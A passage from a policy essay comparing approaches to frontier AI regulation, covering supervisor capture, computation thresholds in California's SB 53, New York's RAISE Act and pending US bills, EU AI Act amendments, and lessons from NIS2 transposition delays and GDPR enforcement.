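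In a fuller answer, Wills suggests moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they have supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. He would also consider overlapping agencies and an official devil's advocate. He thinks that with these protections, the benefits of supervision outweigh the danger. Several of these protections would have drawbacks in AI, though. Moving supervisors would waste what they have learned about a company, a long wait would put off recruits who could earn much more in industry, and overlapping agencies would need more of the already scarce experts.

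The FSA's response to its failure gives the proposal some support. Sants promised more intensive supervision rather than simply a return to a detailed rulebook. The FSA would judge firms on "the outcomes and consequences of their actions" rather than on compliance with any individual rule, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. Sants had concluded that broad principles need a tougher supervisor. But the head of a regulator is more likely to ask for extra staff than for less discretion, so his conclusion is not strong evidence that rules would have done worse.

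Some in the industry would prefer a supervisor that developers fund. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokers police themselves under government oversight. Google took up the idea in June 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, called for something similar in July. Such a body could probably pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models. But it would depend on the industry for funding and much of its staff, so it might be better informed than a government agency but less willing to act on what it knows.

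Capture would also threaten the later move to rules. Schuett and colleagues expect rules to follow as good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, but they set no date or test for the change. A supervisor close to the industry could keep saying that the practices were not ready. Legislators could make such delay harder by requiring the supervisor to review each broad duty every two years and either turn it into a rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

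## The case for writing limits and tests into the statute

Until a supervisor turns a broad duty into a rule, each developer is the first to judge what the duty requires. Several American legislators therefore think Congress should write firmer law now. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman, argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) points to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving technology companies to regulate themselves.

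Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the three leading developers have all abandoned or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI adds that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. That complaint is about American law; Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does require developers to mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't say how far.

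Clear limits also cost less to enforce. A judge can tell from dates and documents whether a company released a model without a licence. Deciding whether the remaining risk was "acceptable" would require the judge to choose between opposing expert witnesses, and the developer could usually afford better ones. Employees and competitors can also recognise and report breaches of a clear limit, which helps an agency with few staff.

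Supporters of detailed statutes also want elected legislators, rather than experts or companies, to decide how much danger the public accepts. Legislators in many countries make a similar choice when they set blood alcohol limits for drivers.

Only this last argument is specifically about the statute. A government agency could also write clear limits that take the judgement away from companies, and ARI would accept that, since it wants standards "ultimately set by government authority", with developers' expertise informing federal rulemaking. So people who agree that companies should not write their own rules may still disagree about how much the legislature itself should write.

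### Four kinds of detail

A statute on frontier AI can be specific in at least four ways:

- A coverage threshold determines which models or developers the law applies to, for example those that use more than a certain amount of computation.
- A prohibition forbids an act or a result, such as releasing a model that can copy itself onto other companies' computers.
- A mandated test specifies an evaluation that the developer must run, perhaps with a passing score.
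- Approval before release means that a model stays off the market until an official or a licensed body agrees to it.

Thresholds and tests depend on measurements, so they can go out of date within months. A ban on a harmful result can last for decades if people still agree on what the harm is. An approval requirement also lasts well, but only because it doesn't specify what the approver should look for.

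These rules also differ in how much work they require of the government. An official can check from a developer's records whether a model crosses a computation threshold, but approving a model before release takes a lot of expert work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for approval before release is only as effective as the responsible agency's capacity allows. In the United States that agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The argument about small agencies therefore supports thresholds and prohibitions much better than it supports licensing.

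### What California and New York fixed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the resulting bill, SB 53, as "much narrower" than its predecessor. It passed the state senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

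SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

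The law is therefore precise about who must report, when, and what penalty a breach can carry, but it doesn't specify a test, a safeguard or a level of risk. A company can even weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is a management-based duty with a few prescriptive rules.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than SB 53, at 72 hours, and higher fines, at up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

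Illinois has since passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

### What the federal bills would fix

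Four notable proposals were pending in Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Some supporters see that as a strength. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, backed the July version because he thinks writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (quoted in Capitol Releases). He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers.

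Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. According to ARI, in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, without a licensing statute. Approval by informal pressure has no published criteria, and a developer may have no obvious way to appeal.

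A statute can set detailed procedures even when it can't fix the technical content. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that received an emergency order could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). Rules like these protect companies as well as the public, and they don't depend on how anyone trains a model.

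The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs wrote with the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer, goes furthest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues observe that the agency could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

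The fourth proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

| Law or bill | What the text fixes | What it leaves open, and to whom | Stronger state law |
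|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Coverage threshold, reporting deadlines, maximum fines | Tests, safeguards and acceptable risk, to developers | Is itself state law; blocks new local rules on the same subject |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | The same matters, to developers | Is itself state law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator, evaluations and a power to block models | Assessment, to independent verifiers | Stays in force |
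| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Testing, to independent verifiers | Stays in force |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government testing before internal or external use; developer liability | Safety standards and limits on growth, to the Commerce Department | Stays in force |
| Sanders–Casar ban | A ban, a pause, and prison terms of up to 20 years | Safety rules and model reviews, to a new department | The sponsors' summary does not mention it |

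The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three regulatory bills, but it is not especially detailed. It would give officials a great deal of power and leave them to write the standards, so it is closer to strong supervision than to a statute full of limits. Only the Sanders–Casar ban would have Congress itself set the most important limit.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes the first part very wide. A prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in December 2026 already meet it, while a developer could point to the many tasks on which people still do better. The definition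 is about as vague as "unreasonable risk", even though the penalty may be 20 years in prison.

Congress has quickly changed its mind about state law. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. By December, Trahan's revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws, and neither did its two rivals. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill.

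The December bills would set minimum federal rules that states could exceed, an approach EU law calls minimum harmonisation. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah. ARI would accept a limited override of state law, but only for functions such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and only once the federal rules were strong enough. Requiring strong federal rules first is reasonable, because a weak federal law that displaced SB 53 would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

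### How a computation threshold ages

Critics of detailed law argue that it goes out of date, and computation thresholds are their best example. Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and officials can check the figure afterwards, but computation is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

The American figure of 10^26 operations first appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. The EU chose 10^25, and most outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, a little above that. As Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, case by case, based on its capabilities.

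In December 2026, the American figure looked too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, and many with considerably less. Some of the models trained with under 10^26 operations advanced the frontier.

Whether a law misses these models depends partly on which computation it counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. If it had covered only the first stage, the total could still have exceeded 10^26. The AI Act's recitals also count the computation used to generate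 synthetic training data.

The other triggers matter as well. Consider a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, an invented figure that fits Kaplan's statement:

- In California, the model falls below the threshold, so Anthropic would not have to publish a report on it. But SB 53 also covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold, and then Anthropic must still have a safety framework for its larger models.
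- In the EU, the model uses five times the threshold. Anthropic would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk, unless it could show that this particular model did not pose such risks.

Anthropic may well have trained larger models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But a rival whose models were all as efficient as the smaller Claude models might have no obligations under SB 53. The law's threshold therefore misses some frontier models, though not necessarily the company that makes them. The EU's threshold probably covers them, and the Commission can designate any that fall below it.

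The gap is likely to widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If so, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start of one year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The compute required would fall to the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months, or after just over two years if efficiency only tripled each year.

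Nesov gives an example with a smaller gain, using his own guesses rather than Anthropic's figures. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the new training methods of 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable model with 10^26, right at the American limit.

Whether a threshold is out of date also depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the number has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to cover only the few most advanced models, it may have to rise as companies spend more on training. SB 1047 would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports critics' concern that the bill might capture routine development while missing smaller but more efficient models. California and New York have never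 clearly said which kind of threshold they want, and nobody can determine what the next number should be until they do.

Legislators could also base the test on features of the developer, such as its spending or revenue. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defined what counts as a company's spending on AI development, including training, security and evaluation. Better engineering can reduce computation more easily than it can reduce spending or revenue. But a small company that reproduces a dangerous capability cheaply would escape such a test, just as it would escape SB 53's heaviest duties if its revenue were below $500 million.

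### How long it takes to change a number

A number that soon becomes outdated does less harm if it can be changed quickly. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold by delegated act when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new number becomes law without a vote.

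Full amendment is slower. The Commission proposed the AI Act's first revision in November 2025, and it appeared in the Official Journal in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was fast for the EU. The table applies Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate to each route but leaves out the time spent preparing the proposal, which can be long.

| Route | Time | Growth in efficiency meanwhile |
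|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, normal scrutiny | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Delegated act, extended scrutiny | 6 months | 2.4 times |
| Full amendment, as in 2025–2026 | 8 months | 3.3 times |
| New statute, as with the original AI Act | More than 3 years | Over 200 times |

Any of the first three routes could keep a threshold reasonably accurate if the Commission acted every year. Even the full amendment took less than a year, but legislators won't reopen the AI Act annually to adjust one figure, because doing so lets governments and companies argue about the rest of the law.

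California has no equivalent of a delegated act for updating its threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. This keeps the legislature in control of who is covered, but a busy legislature can ignore the advice.

Congress can write a bill much faster than it can pass one. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks but was still not law more than four months later. Congress could save time by leaving detail to an agency. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill gave a new official 180 days to write all the regulations it required, though it created the official's post in a single line. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after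 18 months. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would grow about fifteenfold in that time, so any computation figure in the bill would need correcting before it first applied.

### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes

The same revision of the AI Act also shows that the EU can sometimes make specific law quickly. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. In March 2026, the Council added one to its negotiating position, aimed at "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the European Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. They adopted the final text in July. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), less than nine months after it entered the negotiations.

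According to Cuatrecasas, the ban covers marketing or using an AI system to generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material, unless national law provides a defence.

The ban applies to a company that supplies an AI system if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. It also applies if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate technical safety measures. A user breaks the ban only by using the system specifically to produce such material.

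So even this prohibition leaves some detail open. It plainly bans an app that advertises undressing people, but a company that offers a general image generator has to decide which safeguards are reasonable and adequate. The company may choose among filtering prompts, checking finished images and removing certain pictures from the training data. Legislators defined the harm and left most of the engineering unspecified, which should help the ban keep working as image generators change.

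Several circumstances made the ban easier to pass than a limit on catastrophic risk would be. Almost nobody defends the practice, and the harm is visible in the output, so a court does not need an estimate of probability. The ban was also part of a bill that governments urgently wanted because it postponed the August start of duties on high-risk systems. A separate proposal might well have taken longer. The ban is only a few days old and has no enforcement record, so it is evidence that legislators can write specific law quickly, but not that such law works.

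### Making detailed law last

Supporters of detailed statutes have three main ways to keep them from becoming outdated. One is to base coverage on what a model can do rather than on how much computation was used to train it. The Commission's power to designate models depends partly on capability, and the Sanders–Casar definition depends on it entirely. A capability trigger does not weaken as training becomes more efficient. But a developer can only test a model once it exists, and some of the danger may arise during training or internal use. Computation is therefore still useful as an early warning, with capability tests used to correct any misclassifications.

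Another possible trigger is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Loss falls when training methods improve, so it reflects progress that a count of operations does not.

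Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so a statute would have to specify a common text and keep it out of the training data. Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing limits that companies would adopt themselves, and putting one into law would take considerably more work.

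Automatic review dates are the second remedy. SB 53's annual recommendation is a weak version because nothing changes unless the legislature acts. A statute could instead make the threshold expire, but a deadlocked legislature might then leave the law without one. A default change would be safer. For example, the threshold could fall by a factor of six every January unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure. A threshold of 10^26 would become 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 4.6 × 10^23 after three.

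That schedule would keep covering roughly the same level of capability but would bring in many more developers. If computing prices stayed the same, a capability that cost $100 million to train would cost less than $500,000 after three years, and universities and start-ups would fall under duties written for the industry's largest companies. A regulator might decide that the danger justified this, or that it no longer justified the burden. Either way, someone would have to make the decision publicly, whereas under a fixed number the coverage changes without anyone deciding that it should.

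The third remedy is to put lasting prohibitions in the statute and put tests that will go out of date in rules that are easier to amend. A legislature could forbid developers to release a model that gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. A delegated act or agency rule would specify the current tests and the score that counts as substantial help. Legislators would decide which harm to prohibit, and officials could replace a test as soon as developers learned to pass it without making their models safer.

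This division of labour is the most promising of the three, though it leaves more power with officials than it first appears. People can recognise a sexual deepfake without a technical standard, so the statute itself can settle most of what is prohibited. But "substantial help" has little meaning until someone chooses the test, and an agency that set the score too high could make the prohibition almost meaningless without changing its wording. Legislators who want to keep control of the acceptable level of risk would therefore need to specify more in the statute, such as how confident a developer must be that its model does not breach the prohibition, and require officials to explain publicly any change to the score.

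## Does national discretion improve a safety law or delay and divide it?

A law that leaves its tests to officials must also specify whether those officials work for the EU or for its 27 member states. The theory of subsidiarity suggested that national discretion over developers' duties would add delay without making the duties fit any better, but that discretion would still be useful where national institutions differ, for instance in court procedure or emergency response. EU cybersecurity law is the closest precedent for testing both predictions. Cyberattacks, like frontier models, cross borders easily and change faster than statutes, and since 2016 the EU has dealt with them largely through directives.

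### How NIS2 replaced the NIS Directive

The 2016 Directive on the security of network and information systems (NIS) required organisations that provide essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Each government decided which organisations in its country the law covered by listing essential services, finding the organisations that relied on computer networks to provide them, and judging whether an attack on each would cause significant disruption.

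Governments judged this very differently. When the Commission proposed a replacement in December 2020, it pointed out that one member state left some major hospitals outside the law, while another covered almost every healthcare provider. Local needs can hardly explain such a gap, because a ransomware attack on a hospital does much the same damage in either country.

The replacement, NIS2, dates from December 2022. It covers 18 sectors and, with some exceptions, applies automatically to every medium-sized or large organisation in them, so governments lost most of their say over who has to comply. But NIS2 is still a directive. Governments can demand more than it does, and most transposed it late.

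| Date | Step | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Deadline for transposition | All 27 |
| 28 November 2024 | The Commission sends letters of formal notice, which open a legal case | 23 |
| 7 May 2025 | The Commission sends reasoned opinions, the last warning before court | 19 |
| 8 July 2026 | The Commission refers the remaining cases to the Court of Justice | 4 (France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) |

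Six weeks after the deadline, the European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024) listed every member state as late except Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania. The four countries that are still late now face a lump sum and daily penalties if the Court grants the requests in the Commission's *July infringements package* (2026). According to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*, governments in this position usually pass the missing law while the case is running and the Commission then withdraws the case, which weakens the threat. Ireland expected to finish by the end of 2026, more than two years late.

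A similar delay in a frontier AI law could leave a test or threshold out of date before the last parliament had voted on it. The four countries were more than 20 months behind by the time of the court cases. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 20 in 20 months.

The delays in transposing NIS2 are not unusual. Koenig and Luetgert (2009) cite research showing that the Netherlands transposed 58% of the directives adopted between 1995 and 1998 after the deadline. Clearer drafting might help a little, since officials have blamed some of the NIS2 delay on unclear provisions. But Kaeding (2008) found that for EU transport directives, features of the directive explained short delays, while conditions inside the member state explained long ones. If cybersecurity follows the same pattern,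 clearer drafting would have done little to speed up the four slowest countries.

### What the 2026 amendments would take away

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to narrow national discretion under NIS2. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would keep NIS2 as a directive and preserve the general right to set stricter national rules. But governments could no longer add their own technical requirements where the Commission had already set detailed ones. If the Commission specified how energy companies must back up their data, for example, a national government could not require them to keep an extra copy.

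NIS2 already directed the Commission to write such requirements for cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and similar businesses. Under the proposal, the Commission would regularly consider whether other sectors need them too, especially those that operate across borders. Companies could also obtain an EU cybersecurity certificate, and national authorities could not then order extra security audits on the points it covers. The authorities would still supervise the companies, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would help them work together and could recommend joint inspections.

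The European Commission mainly wants to simplify compliance for companies that answer to several national supervisors, each with its own technical demands, and it also expects supervision to become simpler. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) compares three ways of simplifying the rules: guidance and the Commission's existing powers, a limited change to the law, and a fuller harmonisation that would move the cybersecurity requirements of other EU laws into NIS2. The Commission chose the limited change. The summary lists "inconsistent levels of protection for citizens" among the problems but gives no figures on whether national additions have made anyone more or less secure. Its main figure for businesses, savings of up to €14.6 billion, covers all the simplification in a wider package.

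The proposal fits both predictions fairly well. It would remove national discretion over technical duties, starting with companies that sell the same service everywhere, and keep it where inspectors have to work through national institutions. A frontier developer is much more like a cloud provider than a hospital. But the Commission would gain power, so its preference for common rules is not independent evidence that they work better.

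### What research on directives has found

Some political scientists who study transposition have measured discretion directly. A common method is to divide the number of provisions under which a member state "may" do something by the total number of provisions. A directive with 50 provisions, ten of them optional, would score 20%. The method is easy to repeat, but it gives the same weight to a choice between two reporting forms as to a choice of which hospitals to cover.

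Thomson, Torenvlied and Arregui (2007), in *The paradox of compliance*, found that directives with more discretion tended to take longer to transpose. But they also found that infringements were more likely when a government disagreed with a directive that left it little discretion. Discretion may therefore delay a law but make governments more willing to accept it, and the delay could be worthwhile if governments would otherwise resist the law.

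The delays are often long. Thomson, Torenvlied and Judge (2020), in *Incentives to comply*, examined 237 cases, each pairing one of nine directives with a member state. On average, the last national measure took effect 120 weeks after the deadline, and only 37 cases had no delay. These figures overstate the problem, because the last measure may be a small addition to a law already mostly in force. Transposition was faster where governments and national interest groups wanted the directive's standards or higher ones. The article also cites Kaya's finding that countries with more varied interest groups transposed a smaller share of directives correctly, especially when the directives left little discretion.

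These findings don't establish a firm rule. In *How Robust Are Compliance Findings?*, Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012) compared 37 studies and found mixed results for "complexity", a category that combined discretion with text length and other features. They also warned that several publications, including the 2007 article on delays, reuse one set of about 20 directives, so findings that seem to confirm each other may come from the same data. They found stronger support for two other explanations, that governments comply more readily when a directive resembles their existing law and when fewer domestic players can block it. The first suggests that governments would comply less readily with a frontier AI directive, because member states have no comparable regimes for it to resemble.

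Countries can also apply a directive poorly after writing it into national law. Zhelyazkova and Thomann, in *I did it my way*, examined how well national authorities applied 17 directives on migration and justice, social policy, and the environment. They sorted 277 combinations of directive and member state by whether outside experts had found no major practical problems, one, or several. Discretion in the directive raised the chance of one major problem but had no significant effect on the chance of several.

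How governments used their freedom mattered more. Zhelyazkova and Thomann distinguished between adding rules and making existing ones stricter or more specific. Poland and Spain added three kinds of fine for companies that transport illegal immigrants, leaving officials unsure which to use. France made a directive on equal pay stricter by specifying how employers and employees must negotiate over the pay gap. The table gives the estimated chances at different levels of each kind of change.

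| National law compared with the directive | No major practical problem | Several major problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules fewer per provision, on average | 74% | 6% |
| Two rules more per provision, on average | 29% | 49% |
| Less strict | 23% | 53% |
| Stricter or more specific | 74% | 7% |

The last row is the best statistical evidence for national discretion, particularly for minimum harmonisation, and it counts against the prediction that discretion does not improve fit. But Zhelyazkova and Thomann think stricter rules help because they make clear what people must do, and the EU could provide that clarity itself. For a model that is the same in every country, one precise EU duty might bring the same benefit without 27 rounds of drafting.

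### Why the studies say little about safety

These studies measure dates, legal texts and the work of officials, not accidents. Zhelyazkova and Thomann caution that applying a directive properly is not itself a policy outcome. A country could transpose a safety law on time, inspect every company it covers and still suffer a disaster if the law required the wrong precautions.

If researchers find that discretion and delay go together, differences between national policies may be causing both. Princen and Smekal (2022), in *Mapping the legal scope for flexible implementation in EU directives*, coded 164 directives adopted between 2006 and 2015 for the discretion they offer. *Differentiation through flexibility in implementation*, also based on 164 directives from those years, concludes that legislators used discretion more to accommodate differences between national policies than to get laws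 through the EU institutions. Those differences could slow transposition by themselves.

Comparing directives with EU regulations doesn't solve this problem. The choice between them varies by policy area, and Hurka (2020) reports that the Commission uses EU regulations more when euroscepticism rises. If those regulations then met more resistance, the cause could be euroscepticism rather than the type of law.

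The policy areas studied are also a poor match for frontier AI. Angelova and colleagues report that environmental and social policy made up about 12% of directives but were the focus of 22 of the 37 studies. Only five studies covered industrial policy and the internal market, where a frontier AI law would most likely belong. The research therefore gives good reason to expect delay from a directive, but hardly any basis for predicting whether people would be safer under one.

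### The discretion inside the AI Act

The AI Act gives national governments little part in overseeing frontier developers but relies on them to supervise most other AI systems. Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline, which was one reason the duties on high-risk systems were postponed.

Frontier developers' duties did not depend on national authorities, and they began on time. The contrast suggests that national preparation slows a law even when the law needs no transposition. But governments were responsible for only part of the delay, because the technical standards for high-risk systems, which European bodies write, were also late.

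Governments also needed longer to set up regulatory sandboxes, the part of the Act that most resembles a national experiment. In a sandbox, companies try out AI systems under an authority's supervision. Each member state had to have at least one by August 2026, but the 2026 amendments to the Act moved the deadline to August 2027. Some countries started early. Spain, for example, created a sandbox by decree in November 2023, before the Act was final. Supporters of national discretion hope for this kind of initiative, and other countries can learn from it. However, Spain's sandbox tested how companies could meet the proposed EU requirements, not a different set of duties, so it provides little evidence on whether governments should write their own.

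The amendments also moved some supervision from the member states to Brussels. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was built on. The amendments made that power exclusive, with some exceptions. So the AI Office is generally the only supervisor when OpenAI builds an assistant on its own model, but if a Portuguese company builds a recruitment tool on the same model, Portugal's authority supervises the tool.

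This division is sensible because the AI Office already holds the developer's documents and can test the model. National authorities remain responsible in areas such as policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions, where supervision depends heavily on national law and existing agencies. The amendments are too recent to show whether either the AI Office or the national authorities supervise well.

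### Where common rules and central agencies fail

A country that transposes a directive late is not necessarily less safe. The laws that governments passed under the 2016 Directive remained in place after the NIS2 deadline, though they cover fewer sectors. A government may also be late because it is fitting the new duties carefully into a regime that works, as Britain did under the Offshore Safety Directive. The Record reports that ENISA counted thousands of cyber incidents in the year to June 2025, 38% of them in public administration, the worst-affected critical sector. Those figures do not show whether countries that had transposed NIS2 suffered less.

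EU regulations also depend on national enforcement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly in every member state since May 2018, but national authorities enforce it. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads cases against it. For many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, whose authority has faced years of complaints that it is too slow and too lenient.

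In one case, the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for failing to tell people clearly how it used their data. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, told Ireland to reconsider. The fine announced in September 2021 was €225 million. Although the law's text was the same everywhere, its enforcement depended on where the company had its office. Ireland may have read the law differently in good faith, but the pattern fits the spillover model, since one country bore the cost of policing a company that people used in all the others.

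This is a serious objection to relying on an EU regulation alone, but it does not strengthen the case for a directive. A directive would usually leave enforcement to national authorities too, and the law itself would also differ between countries. In 2016, on the same day as it adopted the GDPR, the EU adopted a directive on the use of personal data by police. Ten years later, according to the European Commission, Germany had still not passed the necessary rules for its Federal Police, and six other countries had incorrectly transposed provisions on people's rights over their data. In 2025 the EU responded to the slow GDPR cases with another regulation, which sets deadlines for cross-border investigations.

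The EU adopted a similar pair of cybersecurity laws on the same day: NIS2 and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation for banks, insurers and investment firms. DORA's duties have applied in every member state since January 2025. Governments still had to set penalties and report them to the EU, and in July 2026 the European Commission opened cases against Spain, France and Latvia for not reporting all of theirs. Spain and France are also among the four countries in court over NIS2. In both countries, banks have been under DORA's duties since 2025, even if the penalties for breaking them are unclear, while hospitals' duties under NIS2 had still not become national law.

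An EU regulation applies directly, which saves the time that parliaments take to transpose a law. Member states must still provide inspectors and other means of enforcement, and sometimes they do not. According to the same European Commission announcement, Bulgaria failed to name an authority or set penalties under a 2019 EU regulation on chemicals that people can use to make explosives.

A central supervisor avoids differences between inspectors, but there may be nobody else to catch its mistakes. Aviation had this problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, when authorities around the world relied heavily on the US regulator's approval. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Independent authorities had done little to prevent the crashes, but they ended the danger sooner after the second one, when China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

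A rough calculation shows that adding supervisors can catch more dangerous models but also block more safe ones. Suppose a well-staffed central office misses 10% of dangerous models, while a smaller national authority misses 40%. If three national authorities review each model independently and any of them can block it, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the dangerous ones, fewer than the central office. But if each authority also wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, the three together would block 27% of them, and 27 authorities would block 94%.

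The benefit also depends on the reviews being independent. If all three authorities read the same report from the developer and hire the same evaluators, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share they miss could be close to 40%. If a directive assigned each developer to the authority in its home country, there would be only one reviewer, and probably a weaker one. The danger of a single point of failure is therefore a good reason for a second opinion, but not for 27 sets of duties. The EU could get a second opinion from evaluators who report to someone other than the AI Office. The AI Act already provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to risks it may have missed.

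### A comparison that could settle the question

The January 2026 proposal could produce much better evidence. If the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, the Commission may fix technical requirements sector by sector, and governments would lose the right to add their own in those sectors. Researchers could have the same professional test team attack a sample of consenting organisations in every member state before and after a sector changes over, and do the same in sectors where national additions remain.

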